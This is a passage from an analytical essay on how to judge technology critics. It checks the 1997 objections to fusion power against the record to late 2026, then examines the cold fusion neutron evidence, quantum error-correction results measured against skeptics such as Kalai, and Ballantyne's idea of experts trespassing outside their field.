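Fusion researchers replied in May in letters that the magazine headed *Development of Fusion Power Seen as Essential to World's Energy Future* (1997). Farrokh Najmabadi and his colleagues, who designed conceptual power plants, wrote that Parkins was wrong about what determines a reactor's size. They argued that it depends mainly on how well the magnets confine the plasma, because 80% of the energy leaves as neutrons, which heat the blanket throughout its volume. L. John Perkins of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory accepted that the conventional tokamak might never make a good commercial reactor, but he disputed Parkins's claim that the argument applied to every kind of fusion machine. He gave laser fusion as a counterexample, because liquid could protect the chamber wall.

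Several of the replies cited favourable reviews by independent panels, including a 1995 presidential panel that found no insurmountable obstacle. The three critics answered that the panels had judged the direction of research, not whether a power plant was feasible, and that nobody had yet done the engineering development. That was a fair point in 1997, but it also weakened the critics' own case, since nobody could know that undeveloped engineering would fail.

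### Checking the wall

Parkins gave no calculation in his letter, but Stacey calculated that a plant producing 1,200 megawatts (MW) of electricity, with a water-cooled wall of ordinary stainless steel, would need a wall radius of at least about 1.5 metres and a wall area of at least about 600 square metres.

Stacey's wall area of 600 square metres is easy to check. A plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity needs 3,000 MW of heat to produce 1,200 MW. If neutrons carry away four fifths of that heat, the remaining 600 MW comes to 1 MW per square metre, twice Stacey's limit for this kind of wall. He accounts for the difference by assuming that half the remaining heat goes to the divertor, a separate component that collects the plasma's exhaust. His figure is right under that assumption, but it sends 300 MW to a part that has its own severe heating problem.

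Stacey also claimed that advanced alloys cooled by liquid lithium could cut the area to about 40 square metres. By his own formula, this would put about 7.5 MW on each square metre, more than any of the limits he listed. At 3 MW per square metre, which he reported as a more practical limit for vanadium alloys, the wall would need an area of about 100 square metres and a radius of 0.63 metres. This correction doesn't change his main conclusion, because confining the plasma already required a radius of about one metre.

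The two sides disagreed less about size than their language suggests. Parkins had said the chamber would be at least 15 metres across. Stacey's preferred example of a modern design had a ring radius of 5.6 metres and a wall radius of 1.4 metres, which makes the chamber 14 metres across. Parkins was roughly right about the size of a tokamak plant, though for most wall materials heat was not what determined it.

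His comparison with fission was sound too. A large modern fission reactor has roughly 5,000 square metres of fuel-rod surface packed into a core about three metres across and four metres high. The heat passing through each square metre is similar to what Stacey allowed for his steel wall. Fusion is awkward because the heated surface has to surround the fuel, and the blanket, shield and magnets have to surround that surface.

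### Neutrons, leaks and complexity

Parkins's claim that utilities would have to replace the vacuum vessel was weaker because, like Smalley's objection about fingers, it assumed a feature that the actual designs didn't have. For years, designers had put about half a metre of blanket between the plasma and the vessel, partly to protect the vessel. Stacey wrote that only the innermost few centimetres would need frequent replacement, about once a year if they were stainless steel, and that parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last as long as the plant.

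Yearly replacement is still a serious burden, because it means shutting down the plant and sending robots into a radioactive chamber. Stacey hoped that ferritic steels and vanadium alloys would last longer. Krumhansl's complaint still applies to these materials, since engineers have no facility that can expose them to fusion neutrons at the doses a power plant would produce.

Stacey pointed out that the teams running the largest tokamaks had already found and repaired leaks, though mostly without having to deal with radioactivity. He also wrote that 50 years earlier, a jet airliner would have looked too complicated to work. His best evidence was ITER, an international tokamak that then existed only as a detailed design. Engineers had put about 1,500 person-years into the design, with $800 million of supporting research, and reviewers in four parts of the world thought it would probably work.

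ITER's later history is less encouraging. In 2022, with assembly well under way in France, the project found that cooling pipes had cracked and that sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together properly. It had to take apart some of the assembly. The repairs succeeded but took years, even though the machine wasn't yet radioactive.

### What a utility would pay

Stacey projected that by the middle of the 21st century, fusion electricity would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants, 25% more than coal power and twice as much as gas power. He meant this as a defence, and noted that the comparison left out any tax on carbon dioxide and any saving on nuclear waste. But in 1994 EPRI had asked utility engineers what they would require from a fusion plant, and their first condition was a lower lifetime cost than proven competitors. By Stacey's figures, fusion would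 not meet that condition unless governments changed the prices.

The 50% figure also assumed better plasmas than anyone had produced. Stacey wrote that advanced operation had halved the projected cost of fusion electricity, so without it the premium over fission would have been about 200%. The design studies he cited showed that saving only at the highest level of plasma performance. By the end of 1998, the best experiment had briefly reached less than two thirds of that level.

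Robert Hirsch, who had run the US government's fusion programme in the early 1970s, pressed the same point about cost. In 1997 he and two colleagues put the cost of a fusion core at 30 times that of a fission core. Stacey suspected that the figure compared unlike things, and said the core is usually less than 10% of a fission plant's direct cost. That second point is weaker than it seems, because if the core is 10% of the cost and becomes 30 times as expensive, the whole plant costs 3.9 times as much. Even if the core is only 5%, the plant costs almost two and a half times as much.

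Hirsch later repeated the argument in Issues in Science and Technology's *Fusion Research*, this time using mass. Engineers at Livermore had calculated in 1994 that ITER would weigh more than 60 times as much as a fission core of comparable power. Mass is a crude guide to cost, and ITER is an experiment that doesn't need to be economical. But Hirsch also reported that its estimated cost had risen to over $50 billion, about five times the early estimates, and an increase that large would matter to a utility.

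### Where fusion stands in late 2026

In December 2022 the laser at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Livermore, became the first machine to get more energy from fusion than it delivered to its target. It delivered 2.05 megajoules of light and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a Q of about 1.5. No tokamak had yet passed Q = 1, although Stacey's 1999 report had ranked this kind of laser fusion among the approaches furthest from a reactor, needing a 100,000-fold improvement in confinement compared with 20-fold for the tokamak.

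The same experiment is a long way from a power plant. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity. About half a percent of that reached the target, and at that efficiency a plant would need a Q of about 500 by the formula above. More efficient lasers would help, but the physicist John Holdren describes other gaps in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), which he updated in 2026. NIF fires about two shots a day, and a power plant would need about ten a second. Each fuel pellet cost around $10,000 when Holdren last checked. A plant that got 100 megajoules from a pellet would make about 11 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth roughly a dollar.

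The best tokamak result has a lower Q but came from conditions closer to those of a power plant. In 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, released 69.3 megajoules over six seconds, for a Q of 0.33. Holdren calculates that JET used about 70 times as much electricity as its fusion energy could have generated. This overstates the gap for newer designs, because JET's copper magnets consumed much of that electricity, and newer designs use superconducting magnets, which carry current without resistance.

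ITER was supposed to take tokamaks past this point about ten years ago. When Hirsch wrote, the project was expected to finish in 2027. Under the schedule it adopted in 2024, experiments with deuterium and tritium begin in 2039. Assembly has gone better since 2024. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the plasma chamber almost six months ahead of the new schedule. They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two should follow in the first half of 2027.

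The main technical change since 1997 is that newer superconductors can produce much stronger magnetic fields. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises as the fourth power of field strength. ITER's field at the centre of the plasma is 5.3 tesla. SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts, can reach 12.2 tesla. That is 2.3 times ITER's field, so SPARC could produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre.

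This is the best answer so far to Lidsky's claim that a tokamak must be huge. But it makes Parkins's problem worse, because stronger magnets allow a smaller reactor without making its wall any tougher. If engineers halve every dimension of a reactor and keep its power the same, the wall has a quarter of the area, so each square metre receives four times the heat and neutrons.

SPARC had not started operating by early December 2026. The chief executive said in August that it was about 80% complete (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026), who writes for the company, expected operations to begin "in coming months". In 2021 CFS had aimed to show net energy by 2025. The company has tested 13 of its main magnets with consistent results, and it designed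 the machine for a Q above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that target and still pass 1. If SPARC works, it will settle an important question about plasma physics and magnets, but it will not generate any electricity.

Investors are funding fusion companies before the result is known. CFS raised $1 billion in August 2026, after $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Fusion startups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Another company, Helion, has promised to supply electricity to Microsoft in 2028. CFS plans to build ARC, a 400 MW plant in Virginia, which the American Nuclear Society reports is due to start in the early 2030s.

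People in the public programmes are more cautious. In a Financial Times interview reported by TechSpot, ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, said he expected experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within ten years, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. A power plant could not sell such short bursts to a grid. Other obstacles from the 1990s remain. Researchers have bred tritium only on a laboratory scale, and a failure inside the plasma chamber could still mean months of repairs.

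### How quickly costs might fall

The first plant of any kind is expensive, so the case for fusion depends on later ones being cheaper. The usual measure is the experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its total installed capacity doubles. If the first plant costs C₁ and the experience rate is r, then after d doublings a plant costs

C = C₁ × (1 − r)ᵈ

No one can measure the rate at which fusion's costs fall, because nobody has built a commercial plant. Earlier projections assumed rates of 8 to 20%. A team at the Swiss university ETH Zurich looked for a better basis and published its estimate in *Nature Energy* in 2026. Costs tend to fall slowly for other technologies with large units, complex designs and plants adapted to each site. Fusion plants would be very large and extremely complex, with a moderate need for adaptation, so the team concluded that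 a rate of 2 to 8% was more likely. *Nuclear energy*, a summary for policymakers by Tang, Noll and colleagues, advises against relying on fusion unless somebody develops designs with different characteristics. For comparison, *A new warning for fusion's future economics*, in Developments Today, gives rates of 2% for fission, 12% for onshore wind, 20% for lithium-ion batteries and 23% for solar modules.

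Small differences in the rate have very large effects. The table shows how many plants must be built to halve the cost, starting from a single plant and assuming all plants are the same size.

| Experience rate | Doublings needed | Total plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | About 21 billion |
| 5% | 13.5 | About 11,700 |
| 8% | 8.3 | About 320 |
| 20% | 3.1 | About 9 |

CFS talks of building thousands of plants. If the cost per plant falls by 5% each time the number built doubles, halving it would take 11,700 plants the size of ARC, which together would produce more electricity than the world uses today. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, a single large country could halve it in one construction programme.

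The estimate treats fusion as a member of a class of similar technologies, but technologies within such a class can vary a lot. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) reports historical rates for fission of 2 to 15%, depending on the country and the design, and rising costs in some places. A range of 2 to 8% therefore looks rather narrow. Tang and colleagues allow that the comparison might not apply to a company that made compact, identical plants in a factory. A low rate also matters less if the first plant is cheap, or if buyers will pay extra for clean power that doesn't depend on the weather.

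Even so, the burden of proof has moved to the advocates. Böhnlein and colleagues, economists in Berlin, collected cost figures from 56 sources. For magnetic fusion, the average construction cost falls from $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant to $6,086 for a tenth, or about 20% each time the number of plants doubles. If it fell by 5% instead, the tenth plant would still cost about $10,600. In their own simulations, electricity from mature plants costs $110 to $144 per megawatt-hour. They calculate that the underlying studies imply learning rates above 30%, which they consider very optimistic. Lingxi Tang, in the IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, likewise describes a large gap between what earlier studies assumed and what the evidence supports. Böhnlein and colleagues give Tang's range of learning rates as 8 to 20%, but those are the earlier assumptions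 that Tang's team rejected.

Fusion researchers increasingly accept that cost is the next test. MIT Sloan's *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) describes a study, co-written by the leading tokamak physicist Dennis Whyte, of what fusion would need to compete in electricity markets.

### Scoring the critics and the advocates

| Objection | Stage | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
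|---|---|---|---|
| None on the physics: Lidsky and Parkins allowed that it might work | Shown once | NIF passed Q = 1 in 2022 | Nothing to score |
| Wall heat forces every fusion reactor to be huge (Parkins, 1997) | Works reliably | Roughly true of water-cooled stainless steel; calculations for other materials allow smaller walls | Upheld in part |
| Heat, neutron damage and leaks will prevent a practical plant (Parkins, 1997) | Works reliably | Nobody has built a plant | Open |
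| Nobody will want a deuterium-tritium reactor (Lidsky, 1983) | Affordable | Investors are paying for development; no plant has sold electricity | Open |
| Fusion power will cost several times as much as existing power (Parkins, 1997) | Affordable | Projections vary widely; no plant has tested them | Open |
| Present designs will not become practical within a hundred years (all three, May 1997) | Ready by a date | 71 years remain | Open |

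After almost 30 years, the critics' most important claims are still unsettled because only a working power plant could refute them. That should not count in the critics' favour, and the lack of a plant should not count fully against fusion, because governments never funded the fast programme on which some of the early dates depended. A 1976 US plan projected a demonstration reactor around 1990 on its largest budget and none on its smallest, and actual spending ended up near the bottom of the range.

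The advocates' forecasts are easier to score.

| Forecast | Stage | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method for controlling fusion (Bhabha, 1955) | Shown once | 1975 | Missed |
| First controlled fusion reaction (US teams, 1979) | Shown once | 1981 | Missed |
| Demonstration power plant (US Congress, 1980) | Works reliably | About 2000 | Missed |
| ITER complete (original schedule) | Shown once | About 2017 | Missed; still under assembly |
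| Net energy from SPARC (CFS, 2021) | Shown once | 2025 | Missed; not yet running |
| Electricity for Microsoft (Helion) | Works reliably | 2028 | Not yet due |
| ARC power plant (CFS) | Works reliably | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
| Electricity 50% dearer than fission (Stacey, 1999) | Affordable | About 2050 | Not yet due |

The advocates were right that the physics could work, but wrong about nearly every date that has passed. The dates that slipped came mostly from governments and companies raising money for a particular machine. Other forecasts have stayed near the middle of the 21st century for three decades. The 1995 presidential panel and Stacey's 1999 report both expected fusion power around then. In 2026 Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, still thought a commercial reactor most likely around mid-century, after a pilot plant in the late 2030s. Holdren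 would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*, go further and call energy uses highly unlikely, despite the private investment.

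## Which measurement would settle the dispute? Cold fusion and quantum computing

Only a working power station could refute the main objections to fusion power. Other disputes cost much less to settle, because the two sides expect different values for something a laboratory can measure. A measurement is decisive if instruments can distinguish the two values and both sides committed to them before seeing the result.

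In the cold fusion dispute, the decisive measurement was the number of neutrons coming out of a glass cell, and within months the results had gone against the advocates. In quantum computing, it was whether a larger error-correcting code makes fewer mistakes than a smaller one. Researchers took almost thirty years to establish that it does, contrary to the critics' position.

### What Pons and Fleischmann reported

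On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had passed a current between a platinum wire and a palladium rod through heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. The current splits the water, and the palladium absorbs the deuterium. They said some cells gave off more heat than electricity or chemistry could explain, in one case more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium.

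They calculated this extra heat rather than measuring it directly, subtracting the power going in from the heat coming out and correcting for the energy that escaped as gas. For heavy water, the correction is about 1.54 watts per ampere of current. If the gases recombine inside the cell, that energy stays behind as heat, and an experimenter who assumes it has escaped will find up to 1.54 watts of "excess" per ampere. Recombination alone cannot account for the largest claims, but those also depended on careful calibration.

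Nuclear physicists objected that deuterium nuclei repel each other and sit further apart in palladium than in deuterium gas. Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated in 1989 that a pair in a gas molecule fuses at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ per second. Producing one watt from a cubic centimetre of palladium would require a rate more than 50 orders of magnitude higher. The physicists also said that if fusion were happening anyway, the radiation would make it obvious.

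These critics were outsiders to the experiment because they did not work with electrochemical cells, but Pons and Fleischmann, who claimed a nuclear reaction, were just as much outsiders to nuclear physics.

### Counting the neutrons

Two deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common:

- They form helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.27 MeV.
- They form tritium and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV.

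Deuterium fusion releases an average of 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules, per reaction. One watt is one joule per second, so producing it takes about 1.7 trillion reactions a second. Half of those reactions release a neutron, or about 850 billion neutrons a second. Anyone working beside an unshielded cell would receive a fatal dose within hours.

Pons and Fleischmann reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, roughly 20 million times too few to account for a single watt of heat. They noticed the mismatch and attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. The neutron count was also unreliable. They had inferred it from gamma rays, and in May 1989 Richard Petrasso and colleagues at MIT showed that the published gamma-ray peak was narrower than the detector could have produced.

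A failure to find neutrons only counts if the detector could have found them. The main attempts to repeat the experiment were far more sensitive than they needed to be:

- A team from Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory put the rate below about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ neutrons per second for each pair of deuterium nuclei. In a cubic centimetre of fully loaded palladium, that is at most one neutron every two minutes or so.
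- At Caltech, Nathan Lewis's group looked for heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium and helium, and found no sign of fusion in any of them.
- Britain's Harwell laboratory, which had Fleischmann's advice, used three designs of calorimeter and also found nothing. It did find several ways to be fooled, including electrical noise in neutron counters.
- Michael Salamon, a physicist at Utah, monitored cells in Pons's own laboratory for five weeks. He found that known fusion reactions could be producing no more than about a millionth of a watt.

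Pons replied that one cell had produced a burst of heat while Salamon's computer was down after a power cut. But neutrons from the burst would have made the sodium in Salamon's detector radioactive for many hours, and Salamon found no such radioactivity either.

A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989 that it had seen no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It opposed a special programme but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments. In 2004 the department asked 18 reviewers to look again. They split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. Two thirds were unconvinced that nuclear reactions were occurring, and only one found the evidence convincing. Their overall conclusion was much like the 1989 panel's.

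Google later spent about $10 million on a new search for cold fusion, according to *Google funds cold fusion research results still negative*. The team suspected scientists had dismissed the subject too early. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette and colleagues (2019) reported that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". They still thought the dismissal might have been premature, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019).

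In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball describes a later paper by the same team, published in 2025, as a vindication, but it vindicated only their interest in hydrogen inside palladium. They fired deuterium ions into palladium and found that loading the metal with more deuterium raised the rate of ordinary fusion by about 15%. They tracked the fusion by counting neutrons.

### The defenders' different reaction

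Defenders of cold fusion mostly accept that the neutrons are missing. They propose that the deuterium nuclei form helium-4 instead and give their energy to the metal as heat. This reaction is known, but it occurs in only about one in ten million ordinary deuterium fusions, and it releases a gamma ray of 23.8 MeV. The defenders therefore have to explain why the nuclei fuse at all, why a very rare outcome becomes almost the only one, and how the energy spreads through the metal without producing easily detectable gamma rays or fast particles.

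Their proposal does predict a measurable amount of helium. At 23.8 MeV per reaction, one watt of heat would produce about 260 billion helium atoms a second, or about 0.0008 cubic centimetres of helium a day. Ordinary air contains that much helium in 160 cubic centimetres, less than a cupful, so a leak of that size would produce the same reading. The defenders told the 2004 reviewers that they had found helium in five of sixteen cells producing excess heat, mostly at levels close to the background. Helium could in principle be as decisive as neutrons, but only if an independent laboratory measured heat and helium together in a well-sealed cell and the two rose in the expected proportion.

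### Why noise looked fatal to quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems such as single ions or small superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a combination of two states, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are numbers called amplitudes. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently and so break widely used encryption.

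Several physicists doubted that a quantum computer could ever run. Rolf Landauer of IBM pointed out that amplitudes vary continuously, so small errors would build up as they do in an analogue machine. He suggested that papers on quantum computing carry a warning that the scheme "probably will not work". William Unruh calculated in 1995 that contact with the environment becomes much more damaging once a computation lasts longer than ħ / (k_B × T), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Even at a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, that time is less than a nanosecond. Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called the large-scale machine an experimenter's nightmare in 1996. Both worked close to the field, and Haroche later shared a Nobel Prize for controlling single quantum systems.

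The arithmetic supported the skeptics of quantum computing, because errors build up over many steps, as they do in mechanosynthesis. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of error, a thousand operations will all succeed 37% of the time, but a million will almost never all succeed. Factoring a number large enough to matter takes billions of operations.

### How quantum error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Nobody can copy a qubit in an unknown state, and measuring it destroys the combination. Shor found a way round both problems in 1995. The simplest part of his method protects against a qubit flipping between 0 and 1:

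1. Spread the state over three qubits, as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. These are not three copies, because no single qubit holds the state.
2. Check whether the first and second qubits match, and whether the second and third match. The checks don't reveal whether the qubits are 0 or 1, so they leave a and b alone.
3. Work out the error from the mismatches. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has flipped. If only the second fails, it was the third qubit, and if both fail, it was the middle one.
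4. Flip that qubit back.

This also addresses Landauer's point about small errors. A slight disturbance leaves the qubit in a combination of "not flipped" and "flipped", and the check forces it into one or the other. Errors can also change the sign between the 0 and 1 parts of a qubit's state, so Shor's full code needed nine qubits. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) notes that later codes needed only five.

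If each qubit flips independently with probability p, the three-qubit code fails only when at least two flip, which happens with a probability of about 3p². An error rate of 1% becomes 0.03%. But the checks use noisy operations too, and a bigger code needs more of them. The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s, says that bigger codes still win if p is below some fixed threshold p_th. For the codes in most recent experiments, the error rate of the protected qubit is roughly

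p_L = A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1) / 2)

where A is a constant and d is the distance of the code, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the stored information without any check noticing. A group of physical qubits protected in this way is called a logical qubit. When the distance goes up by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of

Λ = p_th / p

Adding qubits helps if Λ is above 1, but the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) points out that encoding is self-defeating if Λ is below 1. Measuring Λ is decisive because an experimenter can build two codes of different sizes and compare their error rates.

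The theorem did not show that anyone could get error rates below the threshold. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* says the first codes changed the outlook only "from hopeless to daunting", because they required fewer than one error in 10,000 operations. Later codes raised the threshold to about 1%.

### Dyakonov and Kalai

Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued in 2018 that a useful quantum computer would need at least 1,000 qubits, whose state takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, amplitudes to describe. He asked whether anyone could ever control that many continuous quantities and answered, "No, never." But engineers control the qubits and operations, not the individual amplitudes, and error checks take care of small deviations. Describing 1,000 tossed coins also takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities, even though the coins are easy to handle.

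Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, has made the most testable objections. In one, he questions the threshold theorem's assumption that errors on different qubits are only weakly related. If two qubits tend to fail together, the 3p² calculation no longer applies. Kalai conjectured in 2006 that entangled qubits, whose states cannot be described separately, always have some joint errors, at a rate comparable to the error rate of a two-qubit operation.

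His other objection assumes standard noise. Kalai (2019), in *The Argument against Quantum Computers*, argued that small noisy machines are too weak computationally to produce good error-correcting codes. He predicted that attempts to build distance-5 surface codes, which arrange qubits in a grid, would fail, and that problems would already appear at distance 3. He also predicted that qubit quality could not improve much beyond the best of 2019. To derive a practical limit from the theory, he had to assume that a weakness proved for ever larger machines also restricts what engineers can do with small ones. Kalai (2022), in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will*, calls this step the weak link in his argument.

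### Larger codes with fewer errors

For years, adding qubits usually made errors worse, according to the American Physical Society (2024). Google reversed this in 2023, when a distance-5 code of 49 qubits had a slightly lower error rate than a distance-3 code of 17 qubits, according to Physics World.

A year later, the margin was no longer slim. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) reported a Λ of 2.14 and a 101-qubit code that kept information 2.4 times as long as its best single qubit. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* called this the first clear-cut demonstration of error correction below the threshold.

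The best result so far comes from Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion quantum computer. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checking per run and counted how often it came out wrong. It was wrong in 178 of 15,840 runs at distance 3, 17 of 21,600 at distance 5, and 3 of 29,000 at distance 7. Their Λ is about 12.

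| Experiment | Distance | Physical qubits | Errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 3 | 17 | 3.03% |
| Google, 2023 | 5 | 49 | 2.91% |
| Google, 2024 | 7 | 101 | 0.143% |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 3 | 13 | 0.055% |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 5 | 37 | 0.0038% |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 7 | 73 | 0.0005% |

The last figure is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. A round on Helios also takes thousands of times longer than one on Google's chip. But the trend also appears with other codes and other hardware. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports a 4.5-fold drop in errors with a different family of codes on Helios, and Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) describes a similar improvement in a neutral-atom machine.

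### What is left of Kalai's case

In April 2026 Kalai told Yuval Boger, an executive at a quantum computing company, that the error-correction results were "not strong enough so far to refute my theory", and that efforts to reduce noise would reach a limit. That position is hard to reconcile with his 2019 paper, in which he predicted the failure of codes that Google and Quantinuum have since surpassed.

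The conjecture about joint errors has held up better, partly because people often test a different claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that Kalai expected a thousand operations together to be much less accurate than their individual error rates imply, and that experiments have repeatedly shown otherwise. Kalai (2026), in *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing*, replies that he never predicted this. The reply is fair, because overall accuracy depends on how often something goes wrong, not on how many qubits fail together.

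Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, says the conjecture "remains open" and proposes a direct test. Experimenters would entangle two qubits through a third, so that the two never interact. If each operation causes joint errors at a rate of 0.5%, standard theory predicts a joint error rate for the final pair of 0.5% squared, or 0.0025%. Kalai predicts a rate close to 0.5%. The test would need only a few qubits, but he concedes that experimenters have little interest in trying it.

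The Quantinuum data are already some evidence against Kalai's view. He proves, for a simple model, that joint errors between all pairs of qubits lead to bursts that hit many qubits at once. Suppose the joint error rate were 0.05% per round, about half the error rate that Lavasani and colleagues measured for unprotected two-qubit operations. By Kalai's formula, at least ten of the 37 data qubits in the distance-7 code would then fail together about once in 2,800 rounds, or about 200 times in the experiment's 580,000 rounds. The code reliably corrects at most three errors at once, so dozens of runs should have failed, but only three did. This estimate is rough because Kalai has not given an exact rate and because real machines have more single-qubit errors than the model assumes, which weakens the bound.

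### From fewer errors to a useful machine

A Λ above 1 shows that engineers can suppress errors, but not that anyone has a machine worth buying. Most of these experiments only stored information. Lavasani and colleagues also ran operations on logical qubits, and at distance 5 these had less than a tenth of the errors of unprotected ones. But the operations came from a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate easily. The team says it has not yet shown high-quality versions of the special states needed for the remaining operations, or a full computation that corrects its errors as it runs.

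Helios also has only 98 physical qubits, while Preskill (2025) cites an estimate that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take just under a million and a few days of computation. Better error-correcting codes could reduce the number of qubits needed. If each increase of two in code distance kept dividing Helios's error rate by 12, a distance-19 code of 541 qubits would make about two errors in a trillion rounds.

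That projection assumes no rarer kind of error becomes the main cause of failure. In a simpler code that guards against only one type of error, Google found a burst of related errors about once an hour, or every three billion rounds. A five-day calculation would have about 120 such bursts. The bursts are far too rare to support Kalai's conjecture, but engineers will have to eliminate them or find codes that tolerate them.

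Quantum computers have started to do work that is hard to do any other way. Aaronson, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, writes that for some models of electrons in materials, the best estimates now seem to come from quantum machines. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that a quantum computer used 70 logical qubits for a task that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. None of these machines is yet the large, fully error-corrected computer that Landauer and Haroche doubted.

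### Scoring both disputes

| Objection | Stage | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Utah cells did not produce watts of heat by ordinary deuterium fusion (nuclear physicists, 1989) | Shown once | Neutron counts were millions of times too low | Upheld |
| Pons and Fleischmann had not shown that the heat was nuclear (nuclear physicists, 1989) | Shown once | No reproducible experiment in 37 years | Upheld |
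| No nuclear reaction can produce such heat at room temperature | Physically possible | No good evidence for one, and no proof against it | Open |
| Small errors must build up, as in an analogue machine (Landauer, mid-1990s) | Physically possible | Codes detect and correct them | Refuted |
| A large quantum computer will not work (Landauer; Haroche and Raimond; Dyakonov) | Works reliably | Errors fall as codes grow, but nobody has built a large machine | Open |
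| Attempts at distance-5 surface codes will fail (Kalai, 2019) | Shown once | Google's distance-5 and distance-7 codes worked | Refuted |
| Entangled qubits always suffer substantial joint errors (Kalai, 2006) | Physically possible | Indirect evidence against it; no direct test | Open |

Cold fusion advocates had funding before they had a result that others could repeat. Utah opened a National Cold Fusion Institute in August 1989, and it closed less than two years later. Quantum computing advocates have earned more trust on the physics, but the dates they promise still need checking. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected* (2026) reports a promise of useful, error-corrected quantum computing by 2028. The same roundup includes a claim of quantum superiority that better conventional algorithms had weakened.

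## How much weight do the critic and the record of past critics deserve?

A decisive measurement can take decades, as it did in quantum computing, and funders usually have to decide long before then. If they can't judge the technical argument themselves, they can still ask what qualifies the critic to make it and how often similar critics have been right. The answers are weaker evidence than a good argument about the design, and they are easy to misuse because people remember some critics far better than others.

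### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne (2019) calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. One example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and colds. Medical researchers tested the claim and did not find the promised effects.

Ballantyne holds that expertise in a field requires enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions are "hybridized", his term for those that need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether fusion will supply cheap electricity is one, since the answer depends on plasma physics, materials, construction costs and electricity markets. A materials scientist who declares fusion hopeless and a plasma physicist who promises a price are therefore both trespassing on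 other fields.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has no relevant evidence, the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, or the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks people can rarely justify any of them. A valid mathematical proof is the clearest example of the second defence, but only for machines that satisfy its assumptions.

On the third defence, he cites psychological research. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. Their knowledge carried over because the same physics applied at both depths. In another study, researchers told middle-school students how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave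 a number, because they were used to problems they could solve by adding.

William Parkins's experience with fission reactors was also of mixed use in judging fusion. He learned from it to worry about heat, but not where fusion designers had put the blanket.

An outsider can avoid much of the trouble by making a conditional claim. A statistician who knows no chemistry can calculate how often a product made in a hundred steps would come out right at a given failure rate per step, and leave chemists to supply the rate. Ballantyne also suspects that most important questions require trespassing into other fields, and suggests that nobody should do it alone.

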